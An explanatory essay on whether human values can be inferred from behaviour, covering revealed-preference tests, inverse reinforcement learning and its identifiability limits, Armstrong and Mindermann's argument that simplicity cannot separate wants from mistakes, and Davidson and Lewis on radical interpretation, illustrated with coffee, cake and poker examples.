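# Can human values be inferred from behaviour, and would learning them change what we should want?

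## How can values be inferred from behaviour at all?

Inferring values from behaviour means watching what people do and reasoning back to what they want or care about. Economists have done this formally since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed inferring a consumer's preferences from their purchases, and computer scientists developed a closely related method sixty years later. The problem also concerns psychologists and philosophers, because people's choices often contradict one another and people want things they would disown after a little thought. Two large questions remain. How much of what people want can an observer infer from what they do, and under which assumptions? And could trying to find out change what people value, or even improve it?

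A preference is one person's ranking of options, which may or may not show in what they choose. A value is something a person considers worth wanting or doing, and would give as a reason. Someone can prefer a second glass of wine and still value sobriety.

In 2015 the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed, in a short essay for the website Edge, that machines should learn human values by watching people. He argued that a machine may be superb at pursuing an objective and still act stupidly if the objective is not what people want, and that nobody knows how to write down the right objective. A domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning learns something about how desirable coffee is in some circumstances. It learns what the owner wants so that it can help, without coming to want coffee itself. In an interview that year, Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial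 Intelligence Pioneer*, Russell described the robot seeing a person crawl out of bed, grind some brown things in a noisy machine, do something complicated with steam and milk, and then seem happy.

He did not think this would be easy. "Humans are inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed," he wrote, and their values vary from place to place. He was optimistic all the same, and two of his reasons bear directly on the inference. One is the sheer quantity of evidence, which includes people's attitudes to actions as well as the actions: books, films and the web record who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why. The other is that learning human values does not seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works. (He also thought that the results might instruct people as well as robots.)

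The second reason is the contentious one. A person may make the same hand movement deliberately or by mistake, so anyone inferring values from it has to ask whether the person meant it. An astronomer fitting a theory to a planet's orbit doesn't have to ask this about the planet.

### Four things to learn about a coffee drinker

Suppose Anna chooses coffee from her office machine on 88 mornings out of 100 and tea on the other 12. An observer could try to describe what she does, and so predict tomorrow's drink. Computer scientists call a full description of what she does in every situation her policy. A more ambitious observer would try to find out what she would do without mistakes, where a mistake is a choice she would not stand by after understanding what it implies. If she pressed the tea button half asleep on some of those 12 mornings, those choices don't reflect her preference. It is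 more ambitious still to infer her idealised preference, which is what she would want if she were fully informed and reasoning well. She may not know, for example, that coffee is the reason she sleeps badly. A further question is what is good, for Anna or for everybody, which could differ from anything she would ever want.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) made similar distinctions in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* when he asked what an artificial agent should follow. Besides instructions and expressed intentions, he considered revealed preferences (what a person's behaviour shows she prefers), informed or ideal preferences (what she would want the agent to do if she were rational and informed), interests (what is objectively best for her) and values (what the agent morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it). Revealed preferences correspond to Anna's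 actual behaviour, ideal preferences cover both correcting mistakes and supplying information, and Gabriel splits the good into interests and values.

Gabriel objects to relying on revealed preferences because people choose badly in several ways. Some do not know how their choice will affect them, and some are addicted or care far too little about the future. Others have preferences, sometimes malicious, about how their neighbours should live. Still others have adapted to a hard life and ask for little because they expect little. A machine that treated their modest choices as all they wanted would help to keep them in that position. Gabriel adds that choices provide evidence only about situations people actually face, so there is least evidence about emergencies, which may matter most.

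Using ideal preferences corrects for ignorance and poor reasoning, but the observer must then adjust the preferences he infers from behaviour, and the standard for doing so does not come from his observations. Ideal preferences can also still be cruel. As Gabriel notes, following David Hume, a person can have full information and reason well about means while pursuing any end. Relying on a person's interests instead deals better with self-harm, since people disagree less about the importance of health, shelter and company than about the purpose of life. But stealing may be in a person's interest, and that does not give her a right to steal.

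Gabriel concludes from this that learning from people's existing choices is not enough to make AI ethical, because people could be mistaken, and what they do or already believe does not determine what they ought to do. The argument seems right about the good. It leaves open how much observation can reveal about the more modest targets, and economists and computer scientists have results on those.

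### Do the choices fit together?

Samuelson proposed that if a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, we can count her as preferring the one she bought. A ranking built this way is called a revealed preference, and it assumes that people choose what they prefer. If they do, their choices will not contradict each other, which anyone can check.

Suppose two shoppers each spend €12 a week on coffee and tea. In the first week a coffee costs €2 and a tea costs €1, and in the second week the prices are swapped.

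| Shopper | Week 1 basket | Week 2 basket | Cost of week 2 basket at week 1 prices | Cost of week 1 basket at week 2 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 4 coffees, 4 teas | 8 coffees, 2 teas | €18 | €12 |
| Dan | 5 coffees, 2 teas | 2 coffees, 5 teas | €9 | €9 |

In week 2 Clara could have had her old basket again for exactly €12, but she chose eight coffees and two teas, so she ranks the new basket at least as high as the old one. Her week 1 choice doesn't contradict that ranking, because she couldn't afford the new basket then. In week 1 Dan chose five coffees and two teas when he could have had two coffees and five teas with €3 to spare. In week 2 he did the reverse, again with €3 to spare. If Dan prefers more to less, no fixed ranking fits both choices. Perhaps his tastes changed, or he wanted more tea because week 2 was cold. An economist who calls Dan inconsistent assumes that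 nothing like this happened.

With more than two purchases, contradictions can run through a chain, for example if a shopper picks A over B, B over C, and then C over A when A was cheaper. The generalized axiom of revealed preference forbids such loops, and Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that it is the only condition one needs to check. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) give the modern statement in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*: a set of purchases could have come from a consumer maximising a continuous and increasing utility function (a number for each basket, higher for better) if and only if it contains no loop that includes a strict preference.

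The theorem is powerful because it holds in both directions, but passing the test shows only that at least one ranking fits the behaviour. Other rankings may fit too, and a ranking that fits may be foolish.

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) tested how consistently people choose, using 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices about how to split points between a blue and a red account. The possible splits lay along a line, and its slope set how many red points the person gave up for each extra blue point. After each choice, the computer picked one of the two accounts with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it paid out one round at four points to the euro.

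The researchers measured consistency by how far they would have to shrink a person's budgets before all the contradictions disappeared. The score is the fraction of the budget that remains, so a person with no contradictions scores 1. Dan would score 0.75, because his contradiction disappears once his €12 shrinks to €9. The Dutch adults averaged 0.881, which means their budgets had to shrink by about 12 percent on average. Choi and colleagues found no contradictions in 22.8 percent of the adults, and 45.2 percent scored above 0.95, the threshold that the economist Hal Varian had suggested for being close enough to consistent. Simulated people who chose at random averaged 0.659.

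Most people contradict themselves somewhere in 25 simple choices, but most are far from random. Older subjects were less consistent than young ones, needing cuts 5.1 percentage points larger, and people on low incomes needed cuts 3.3 points larger than people on high incomes. Choi and colleagues also had data on wealth for several hundred households. If the person who ran a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher on consistency, the household had 15 to 19 percent more wealth on average, even after accounting for income and education. Something unmeasured may explain this correlation, but it suggests that part of the inconsistency is poor decision-making and not merely unusual taste.

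A second calculation in the same study gives more reason to doubt that consistent choices reveal what people want. Because the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, nobody who wanted money had a reason to put more points in the account where points cost more. Yet a person who put everything in the blue account every time, whatever the prices, would pass the consistency test perfectly. To detect such errors, the researchers added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the accounts swapped, and scored the combined set. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. They also point out that people may choose consistently because they follow a simple rule to avoid a hard calculation, in which case the ranking an observer infers from their choices may not be the one they hold.

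### From baskets to sequences

Much of what people do makes sense only as part of a sequence. For example, people grind coffee beans in order to make coffee. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of inferring what people want from this kind of behaviour. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng gave the first methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

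Inverse reinforcement learning uses a standard model of decisions over time. The model consists of a set of situations, the actions open to a person in each, and the probabilities of where each action leads. A reward function gives each situation and action a number for how much the person wants it, and a discount factor makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the computer searches for the policy that yields the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the computer is given the behaviour and estimates the reward function behind it.

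Ng and Russell assumed that the behaviour is optimal, but many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. One such function gives zero reward to everything, which makes any behaviour optimal. Others cause more practical trouble. Anna's kitchen routine is optimal if she wants coffee, but it is also optimal if she wants to go through exactly those motions, including the grinding, and does not care what ends up in the cup. A robot that handed her a finished coffee would please her in the first case and deprive her of the routine she wanted in the second.

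Ng and Russell addressed this by picking, among the reward functions that fit, one that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this yields a reward that carries some information about the task. It is a sensible way to get an answer, but the other candidates still fit the data equally well. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir instead combined prior knowledge with the evidence of the person's actions to compute a probability for each possible reward function. Their method makes the remaining uncertainty explicit by spreading probability across the reward functions that the behaviour leaves open.

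Another problem with assuming optimal choice is that it doesn't explain Anna's 12 cups of tea. A perfect chooser who faces the same two buttons every morning takes the better drink every time. She would vary her choice only if she were exactly indifferent between the drinks, and then she would have no reason to split her choices 88 to 12.

### What the noise gives away

The usual repair is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality after a formula from physics: people choose better options more often, with random errors. In symbols,

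P(a) ∝ exp(β × R(a))

where P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, R(a) is its reward, and β (beta) measures how closely choice follows reward. At β = 0 she picks at random. As β grows she comes ever closer to picking the best option every time. For sequences, R(a) gives way to a number that counts everything the action leads to, but the form stays the same.

With two options the sum is short. Divide one probability by the other and the formula becomes

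P(coffee) / P(tea) = exp(β × (R(coffee) − R(tea)))

Anna's ratio is 0.88 / 0.12, or about 7.3, and the natural logarithm of 7.3 is about 2. So β times the gap in reward is about 2, and her choices at the machine can establish only that product. If β is 2, the gap is 1. If β is 0.2, the gap is 10, which means she cares a great deal about getting coffee but her choices are very noisy. If β is 20, the gap is 0.1, which means she chooses very carefully but barely prefers coffee. A strong preference with a lot of noise produces the same pattern of choices as a weak preference with little noise, so observing her for a thousand more mornings would only give a more precise estimate of the product.

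This ambiguity hardly matters for a robot that serves only Anna, since coffee is the better guess in every case. It matters more if she shares one pot with Ben, who takes tea 73 percent of the time. His product of β and gap is about 1, half of hers. If the two are equally careless, her preference is twice as strong as his, and a robot that adds up their rewards should brew coffee. But if Ben is four times as careless as Anna, his gap is twice hers, and the robot should brew tea. The robot cannot tell from their choices at the machine which is true. The same problem can arise with one person. Anna may have a different β when she is half asleep than she does at noon, so equal percentages at breakfast and lunch need not mean equally strong preferences.

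Anna's errors help the observer by showing how strongly she prefers one drink to another. Suppose the machine also offers hot water, and Anna takes coffee 84.4 percent of the time, tea 11.4 percent and water 4.2 percent. The formula puts coffee about 2 units above tea and tea about 1 unit above water. The size of a unit depends on β, but the first gap is twice the second whatever β is. If Anna made no errors, she would take coffee every day, and an observer who then asked her to rank the drinks would learn only their order. Some decisions also depend on the relative sizes of the gaps. For example, a robot low on supplies might have to choose between giving her tea for certain and tossing a coin between coffee and water. The ranking alone doesn't determine which is better for her, but with gaps of two to one, she is better off with the coin toss.

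In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved the general version for people who compare whole courses of events, showing that noisy comparisons of this kind narrow down a person's values more than perfect ones do. They note that the extra information depends very heavily on errors having precisely the assumed form, and that many other kinds of noise would not supply it. So when an observer infers strength of preference from error rates, a good part of the result comes from the observer's assumption about how people make errors.

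### Which ambiguities matter

A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. The reward functions of noisy choosers are never fully identifiable by that standard, but most purposes don't require full identification. Skalse and colleagues propose a better standard, under which the remaining ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use.

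Adding a constant to every reward is harmless in this sense. If coffee and tea each gain 5 units, the ratio of the two probabilities stays the same. The exception is an activity that the person can end early, because a bonus for every minute would give her a reason to continue. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number is also harmless for an optimal chooser. For a noisy chooser, it is harmless if β is divided by the same number and the observer is studying one person whose carelessness stays constant. Multiplying the rewards caused a problem in Ben's case because these conditions were not all met.

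Sequences allow a subtler change with no effect on behaviour. Pay Anna a bonus for entering the kitchen and charge her for it when she leaves, with an adjustment for the delay. The new reward for going from situation s to situation s′ by action a is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor and Φ assigns each situation its bonus. Along any route the bonuses cancel, apart from one term that depends only on where she started. She therefore has no reason to change her route. Computer scientists call this potential shaping, and have known since 1999 that it leaves the best policies as they were.

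The last kind of ambiguity matters, although it looks as harmless as the others. Suppose the office machine burns every second coffee. Anna's 88 percent then reflects the average value to her of a good cup and a burnt one. If tea is set at zero and β at 2, that average is 1. A good coffee might be worth 3 to her and a burnt one −1, or she might not mind burnt coffee, so that both are worth 1. Skalse and colleagues show that, when β is known, a noisily rational person's choices determine her reward function except for potential shaping and this way of redistributing reward among an action's possible results. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has the same result for any level of noise.

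The shuffling makes no difference while the office keeps the old machine. But if the office buys a machine that burns only one cup in ten, the coffee button is worth 2.6 on the first theory and still 1 on the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when actions have different consequences in a new setting, a reward function that fitted the old behaviour perfectly can have any average value there, so the error can be arbitrarily large. The proof requires that rewards depend on how an action turns out, as they do for someone who dislikes burnt coffee.

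But a changed setting is also a source of evidence. At the new machine, Anna will take coffee more than 99 percent of the time if the first theory is right, but still 88 percent of the time if the second is. An observer can therefore test such theories by watching the same person in situations where they predict different choices. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes superficial ambiguities, which come from writing the same wants down in different numbers, from those that more experiments can remove. It gives a method for an observer who can place the person in any environment. The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations, so squaring the number of situations about doubles the experiments. Real observers have much less freedom, and the paper also considers weaker versions of this assumption.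 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that, for one standard model of noisy choice, it can be enough to watch a person act on the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses a series of tasks, and aims to learn a reward function that carries over to tasks nobody has yet observed.

Russell's optimism, then, looks largely justified for someone who chooses rationally apart from random mistakes. Most of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, and more varied observations can resolve much of the rest, but not how strong one person's wants are compared with another's.

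AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists the three models of behaviour on which most methods rest: optimality, Boltzmann rationality, and a close variant of Boltzmann rationality that also allows for future noise. All three assume that people are optimal up to some noise, which is false in most real situations. Anna may take tea every eighth day on purpose, because she likes a change. Under the noise model, each of those cups would count as an error, though an observer who noticed the regular spacing could correct this. Or the coffee button may be larger, and her hand may go to it before she has thought about drinks. An observer using the model would then infer a taste for coffee that she may not have, and more mornings at the same machine would only make the observer surer of it. Swapping the buttons would show that their size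 drives her choice, but to call that a mistake, the observer must already have decided that Anna doesn't care about button size.

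## Why can behaviour not separate what people want from the mistakes they make?

What a person does depends both on what she wants and on how well she acts on it, and an observer sees only the combined result. The noise model avoids this problem by assuming a rule for how people turn wants into actions, with only one unknown number, β. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without assuming such a rule.

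They describe a person as a pair. One part is her reward function, R. The other is her planner, p, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including every bias and error. Together they produce her policy, π:

p(R) = π

The observer has to work backwards from π to p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as possible by supposing that the observer already knows π perfectly, and so can predict everything the person will do. Even then, many different pairs of p and R produce the same policy, and these pairs can imply completely different things about what she wants.

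### The dieter and the cake

Eva tells her friends that she is on a diet. Every evening there is a cake next to a bowl of fruit on her kitchen counter, and she always eats cake. Here are four explanations, with invented numbers for what each food is worth to her.

| Explanation | Worth of cake | Worth of fruit | Her planner | What she eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants cake and acts well | 1 | 0 | Takes whatever is worth most | Cake |
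| She wants health and is weak-willed | 0 | 1 | Takes whatever is worth most, unless cake is in sight | Cake |
| She wants nothing and acts from habit | 0 | 0 | Follows a routine, whatever things are worth | Cake |
| She wants the opposite of what she does and always fails | −1 | 0 | Takes whatever is worth least | Cake |

All four explanations predict that Eva will eat cake tonight, but a friend who wanted to help her would act very differently depending on which one he believed. If she wants cake, he should bring her a better one. If she is weak-willed, he should get the cake out of the house. If she acts from habit, nothing he does matters to her. If she always fails, he should try to prevent everything she does, including going to work and phoning her mother.

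A few experiments might not settle this. Suppose the friend moves the cake into a cupboard, and Eva eats fruit. Her choice fits weak will, if the sight of cake causes her lapses, but it also fits other explanations. She may like cake but not want the bother of opening the cupboard, or seeing the cake may set off her habit. Or she may have wanted fruit while the cake was on the counter, want cake now that it is in the cupboard, and have failed both times.

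An observer can always make repairs like these, because each explanation can be built directly from Eva's policy. To make her a person who wants what she does, the observer gives a value of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and has her planner pick the highest value. To make her a person who always fails, the observer puts a minus sign in front of those values and has the planner pick the lowest. To make her a creature of habit, the observer sets every value to zero and uses a list of what she does in each situation as the planner. All three explanations match her policy exactly, and so does weak will if the observer describes her lapses correctly. Because a policy covers every situation she could be in, watching her on more evenings cannot distinguish these explanations, however unusual the evenings are. A new machine could help with Anna's burnt coffee only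 because the observer there assumed her planner was already known.

Asking Eva what she wants doesn't settle the question, because talking is behaviour too and her policy includes it. If she says she wishes she could stop eating cake, she may be sincere, which fits the weak-will explanation, or she may say it because she likes to sound health-conscious, which fits the cake-lover explanation. People do both. An observer who takes her at her word is assuming that she makes fewer mistakes, or is more honest, when she talks than when she eats. This assumption may be sensible, but her behaviour doesn't establish it.

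Better prediction does not help either. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model they trained further on people's choices in a large collection of psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than the models psychologists had built for the purpose. A model like this approximates π. If it were perfect, its users would be where Armstrong and Mindermann's observer starts. They would know that Eva will eat the cake tonight, but they could not tell from this whether to buy her another one.

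### How badly a helper can go wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives, as Eva's habit does. So her behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function. For example, she might want to eat sand more than anything else, but have a planner that never leads her to do it.

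How much does this matter to someone who wants to help her? The usual measure is regret, which is the difference between the best result the helper could have achieved for her and the result he did achieve, both measured by her own reward function. If h is the helper's policy and V is the value she can expect from it,

Reg(h, R) = (highest possible V under R) − (V of h under R)

Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for a closely related problem. Whatever the helper does, his regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret any helper could have under any reward function.

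The proof compares a reward function R with its opposite, −R. The best outcome under R is the worst under −R, and vice versa. So the helper's regret under R and his regret under −R always add up to the distance between the best and worst outcomes. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be at least half that distance. Choosing the R for which the distance is largest gives the bound.

Suppose the helper must put either cake or fruit on Eva's counter, and each is worth something between −1 and 1 to her. If he puts out cake when she values cake at −1 and fruit at 1, his regret is 2, the maximum possible. If he tosses a coin, his expected regret is never more than 1. He cannot guarantee a lower expected regret by relying on Eva's behaviour alone, so in the worst case he does no better than if he ignored it and tossed a coin.

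This is a worst case, and a helper might reasonably reply that he doesn't need to guard against a secret desire for sand. He could assign probabilities instead. But to calculate how probable Eva's behaviour is if she has a certain reward function, he needs to know how probable each planner is:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p

Suppose that Eva wants either cake or health, and that the helper starts out thinking these equally likely. Suppose also that there are only two possible planners: either Eva does what she wants, or she gives in whenever she sees cake. If the helper starts with a 10 percent probability that she gives in, then after seeing her eat cake he should be 91 percent sure that she wants it. If he starts with 90 percent, he should be only 53 percent sure. Seeing her eat cake on a thousand more evenings would not change either figure, so two helpers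 who start out disagreeing about Eva's willpower will never come to agree by watching her do so.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this rule does not eliminate the explanation that Eva wants the reverse of everything she does, even though that explanation seems absurdly contrived.

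They measure the complexity of something by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of it. If a planner and reward function fit Eva's behaviour, a program that contains the pair can produce her policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes hardly any extra code. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy.

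But a program that contains the policy can also produce three of the four explanations with hardly any extra code. For habit, it adds a reward function that is zero everywhere. For the Eva who wants whatever she does, it adds a reward of 1 for following the policy and a planner that picks the highest reward. For the Eva who always fails, it adds a reward of -1 for following the policy and a planner that picks the lowest reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate because they contain only the policy in another form. All three are about as simple as any pair that fits can be. The weak-will explanation, which many of Eva's friends would give, is not one of these degenerate pairs.

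Simplicity also fails to separate a reward function from its opposite. Write −p for the planner that reverses whatever reward function it receives and then does what p would do. If it receives −R, the two reversals cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

In the case of weak will, this gives an Eva who wants to ruin her health. She does what she wants when she eats the cake in front of her, and she eats fruit by mistake when no cake is in sight. So even if an observer found the right pair, another pair of almost the same complexity would lead to the opposite recommendation on every point.

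Even a small difference in program length can matter, but which of the two pairs needs the extra minus signs depends on convention. In the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit of program halves the probability, so if the minus signs add ten bits, the reversed pair would be about a thousand times less likely. But engineers often write programs that minimise a penalty instead of maximising a reward, and in a programming language designed for that, the reversed pair could be the shorter one. A program contains numbers and a rule for choosing among them. Its length doesn't tell us whether to interpret a high number as something good for Eva.

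Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. One could also count the time a program takes to run, but the habit explanation runs about as fast as the policy itself. Some people have suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. This would exclude all three degenerate pairs but not mixtures of them, such as one in which Eva acts from habit on even dates and, on odd dates, wants to do exactly what she does.

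### How firm is the result?

The theorem and the regret bound are secure, but they are the least surprising part of the paper because they assume nothing about how people plan. One peer reviewer of the draft submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS saw little new in the bound, given what Everitt and colleagues had already proved, and considered the argument about simplicity the main contribution (NeurIPS, 2018).

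That argument depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could design a language in which the right pair for Eva is the single character 0 and every other pair takes pages. They exclude this by considering only "reasonable" languages, in which the steps that build the degenerate pairs are short. But how short is a matter of intuition, and defining a reasonable language is an old and open problem. The reviewer also worried that if the permitted extra length is large, a huge number of pairs count as "among the simplest", so being one of them means little. This is a real gap in the proof, but it offers an observer little help, because he would need to know which pair is right before he could design a language that makes it short.

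The next step has a bigger gap. Occam's razor would choose a degenerate pair over a sensible one only if the sensible pair were clearly more complex, and Armstrong and Mindermann state this only as a conjecture. They argue that a sensible pair has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include how much of each price was due to bias. They also argue that judgements about what is irrational differ between cultures, between people, and in one person from one occasion to the next, so knowing the policy doesn't seem to be enough to determine them. Finally, they note that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to infer wants from behaviour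 for a very long time without finding one.

These arguments are suggestive but leave room for doubt. The detail makes the sensible pair complex, but the policy is complex too, and only the difference between them matters. Consider a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. A list of its moves in every possible position would be enormous, so the shortest description of its behaviour may well be the search method together with the scoring rule, which is the division into planner and reward function that we want. The habit explanation would have to contain both to produce the list, so it would be slightly longer. If people are like the chess program in this respect, the simplest pair is the sensible one, though only by a small margin. Nobody has shown whether they are. The reviewer who had called the assumption unjustified raised the paper's score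 after reading the explanation, but "conjecture" still seems the right word for the assumption.

The argument may also seem to prove too much, since it applies to physics as well, but Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why wants are different. In its example, a physicist claims that gravity does not exist and that invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence will ever change the relative probability of the two theories, because they make the same predictions, but this does no harm because a physicist can use either to calculate an orbit. Evidence also cannot change the relative probability of explanations of Eva's behaviour that make the same predictions, and this does matter, because people who want to help her will act on one of them. This point holds even if the conjecture is false.

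A reply to Armstrong's post gave a more disturbing example than sand. Most people don't take heroin, but someone who tried it would probably behave as if he wanted more. A machine could infer that people want heroin and keep making the mistake of not trying it. This explanation has the same form as the one that says Eva wants to be healthy and keeps making the mistake of eating cake, so it isn't degenerate. Most people accept the explanation about cake and reject the one about heroin because of what they already think about health and drugs.

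Inverse reinforcement learning can still be useful in practice. Another reviewer pointed out that existing methods perform well enough even though nothing guarantees that they find the true reward function, and Armstrong and Mindermann agree that the methods can do well on many well-specified problems. Assuming that people are good at a task does little harm when they are, but it causes problems with tasks that people do badly, which are the ones where they could most use help.

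### Looking inside the head

If behaviour isn't enough, perhaps an observer could look at how a person reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this in an appendix, using a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat her only with one particular pair of cards. He is unlikely to hold it, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call, in which case they compare hands and the winner takes the money, or she can fold and let Bob have it. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, although she wants to win in the first and lose in the second.

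Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure might settle the question. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below half. But the observer needs to know which part of the procedure is the estimate of winning and which part looks at Bob. Armstrong and Mindermann can print their two procedures with helpful labels, and a brain has none. (It would also help to watch Alice on an occasion when she knows Bob's cards, but they think that anyone who interprets a human being in this way is already relying on a great many assumptions.)

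Even very simple cases are hard to interpret without labels. An earlier post by Armstrong, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, describes an agent with two buttons. Its whole program is to press the first button repeatedly until somebody outside presses a switch, then press the second until somebody presses the switch again. We could say that the switch changes what the agent wants, or equally that the agent always wants to press the first button and the switch makes it fail. Even though we know everything about how the agent works, we can't tell which description to use.

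Knowing a person's inner workings can still rule out some explanations of their behaviour. In a talk on the same subject, Armstrong said that even loose assumptions about how knowledge and preferences lead to action exclude a huge number of possibilities, though not nearly enough. Knowing how Eva's brain responds to cake might show that she doesn't weigh options during her evening routine, which would count against the idea that she eats the cake because of a calculation. It would not settle whether the routine expresses what she wants or gets in the way of it.

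### Hume's gap

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as an error, which observation alone cannot supply. They compare inferring a reward function from behaviour to inferring what ought to be the case from what is the case. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that the second inference always needs a further assumption to link the two.

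What Eva wants is also a fact about her, and somebody could know that she wants to be healthy without thinking that she ought to be, or that anyone ought to help her. The "ought" comes in with the planner, because calling the cake a mistake means saying that Eva should have chosen differently, given what she wants. A record of her choices doesn't contain a standard for how she should have chosen, and without one an observer can't tell which choices to treat as evidence of her wants and which to discount. So Hume's gap does lie between behaviour and wants, because people may be making mistakes. Gabriel pointed out a separate gap, between what people want and what is good.

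### How people manage it anyway

People constantly work out what others want, and they usually agree, which seems to count against this result. If a man runs after a bus as it pulls away from the stop, everyone who sees him thinks he wanted to catch it and failed, not that he wanted to run behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their result applies to human observers as much as to machines. If people can do this and largely agree, they must share normative assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple theories and that they did not learn from observing behaviour.

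Some of these assumptions are so obvious that nobody would think to state them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example that somebody who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. Others are more open to dispute, such as the assumption that a person's moral values should count for more than her tastes when the two conflict. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too complex to write by hand.

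People who build machines may add assumptions of this kind without noticing. Armstrong imagines a programmer whose clickbait filter removes an article the programmer thinks is obviously fine. The programmer treats this as a bug and fixes it, which puts the programmer's own values into the filter. Armstrong adds that this works reasonably well because people's values are so similar.

The reply explains why people agree, but people can agree and be wrong. An observer of the man at the bus stop also has wants of her own, unlike a machine watching from outside, so she can ask what she would want if she were running like that. This gives her evidence that isn't in his behaviour, but she has to assume that he is like her, and that assumption is less reliable the more they differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically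 different ways.

Philosophers had already met much the same problem when they asked how anyone could understand a complete stranger. Suppose a man points at a hare and says a word we don't know. The word might mean "hare", or it might mean "rabbit" and he has mistaken the hare for one. What he says depends on both what his words mean and what he believes, just as behaviour depends on both a planner and a reward function. Donald Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter has to work out meaning and belief at the same time. His solution relies on the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the stranger is mostly right.

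In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) extended the problem to desires. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about what he believes, wants or means. Lewis proposes six principles that a correct interpretation of Karl must more or less satisfy, and two bear directly on Eva. Under the principle of charity, we should take Karl to believe and want what he ought to, which in practice means what we would believe and want in his place. This includes the errors we would have made with his evidence and upbringing. Under the rationalization principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.

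These principles rule out the strangest explanations of Eva's behaviour. If she wanted the opposite of everything she does, her desires would never give her a reason for any of it, and hardly anyone would share them. If she wanted nothing, she would have no reasons at all. Lewis also explains more deeply than Armstrong and Mindermann why we may rule these out. They treat normative assumptions as beliefs that an observer adds to the evidence. For Lewis, principles like charity are part of what the words "belief" and "desire" mean. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he writes that to desire fame just is to have that desire according to the best overall way of interpreting people like you. On this view, a person who says that Eva secretly wants the reverse of everything she does is misusing the word "want", rather than proposing an unlikely theory about her.

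Lewis would not have found the theorem alarming, since it leaves out all of his principles. He wrote that if anyone proved that two different interpretations of Karl could perfectly satisfy every known principle, this would only show that we had not yet found all the principles. He acknowledged that this was a statement of faith. But he agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann that facts about someone's behaviour determine what they want only when combined with principles that do not come from the behaviour.

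McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, rejects charity as one of those principles. He argues that if we had to find people mostly right in order to interpret them, doubts about whether we know anything of the outside world could never arise, which he finds absurd. His objection concerns beliefs, but with desires the more pressing worry is that charity makes the interpreter's own values the standard. Lewis saw this and asked in reply whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold.

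The worry is practical in Eva's case, because the principles leave two possible explanations and don't all favour the same one. Rationalization favours the view that she wants cake, since this gives her a good reason to eat it. What Charity favours depends on who is interpreting her. A friend who watches his own weight will think she wants to be healthy and keeps giving in, while one who thinks diets are silly will think she enjoys her cake and says the expected things about it. Lewis admits that when no interpretation satisfies all the principles, different compromises may be equally good, and one of his examples is the confused desires of a compulsive thief.

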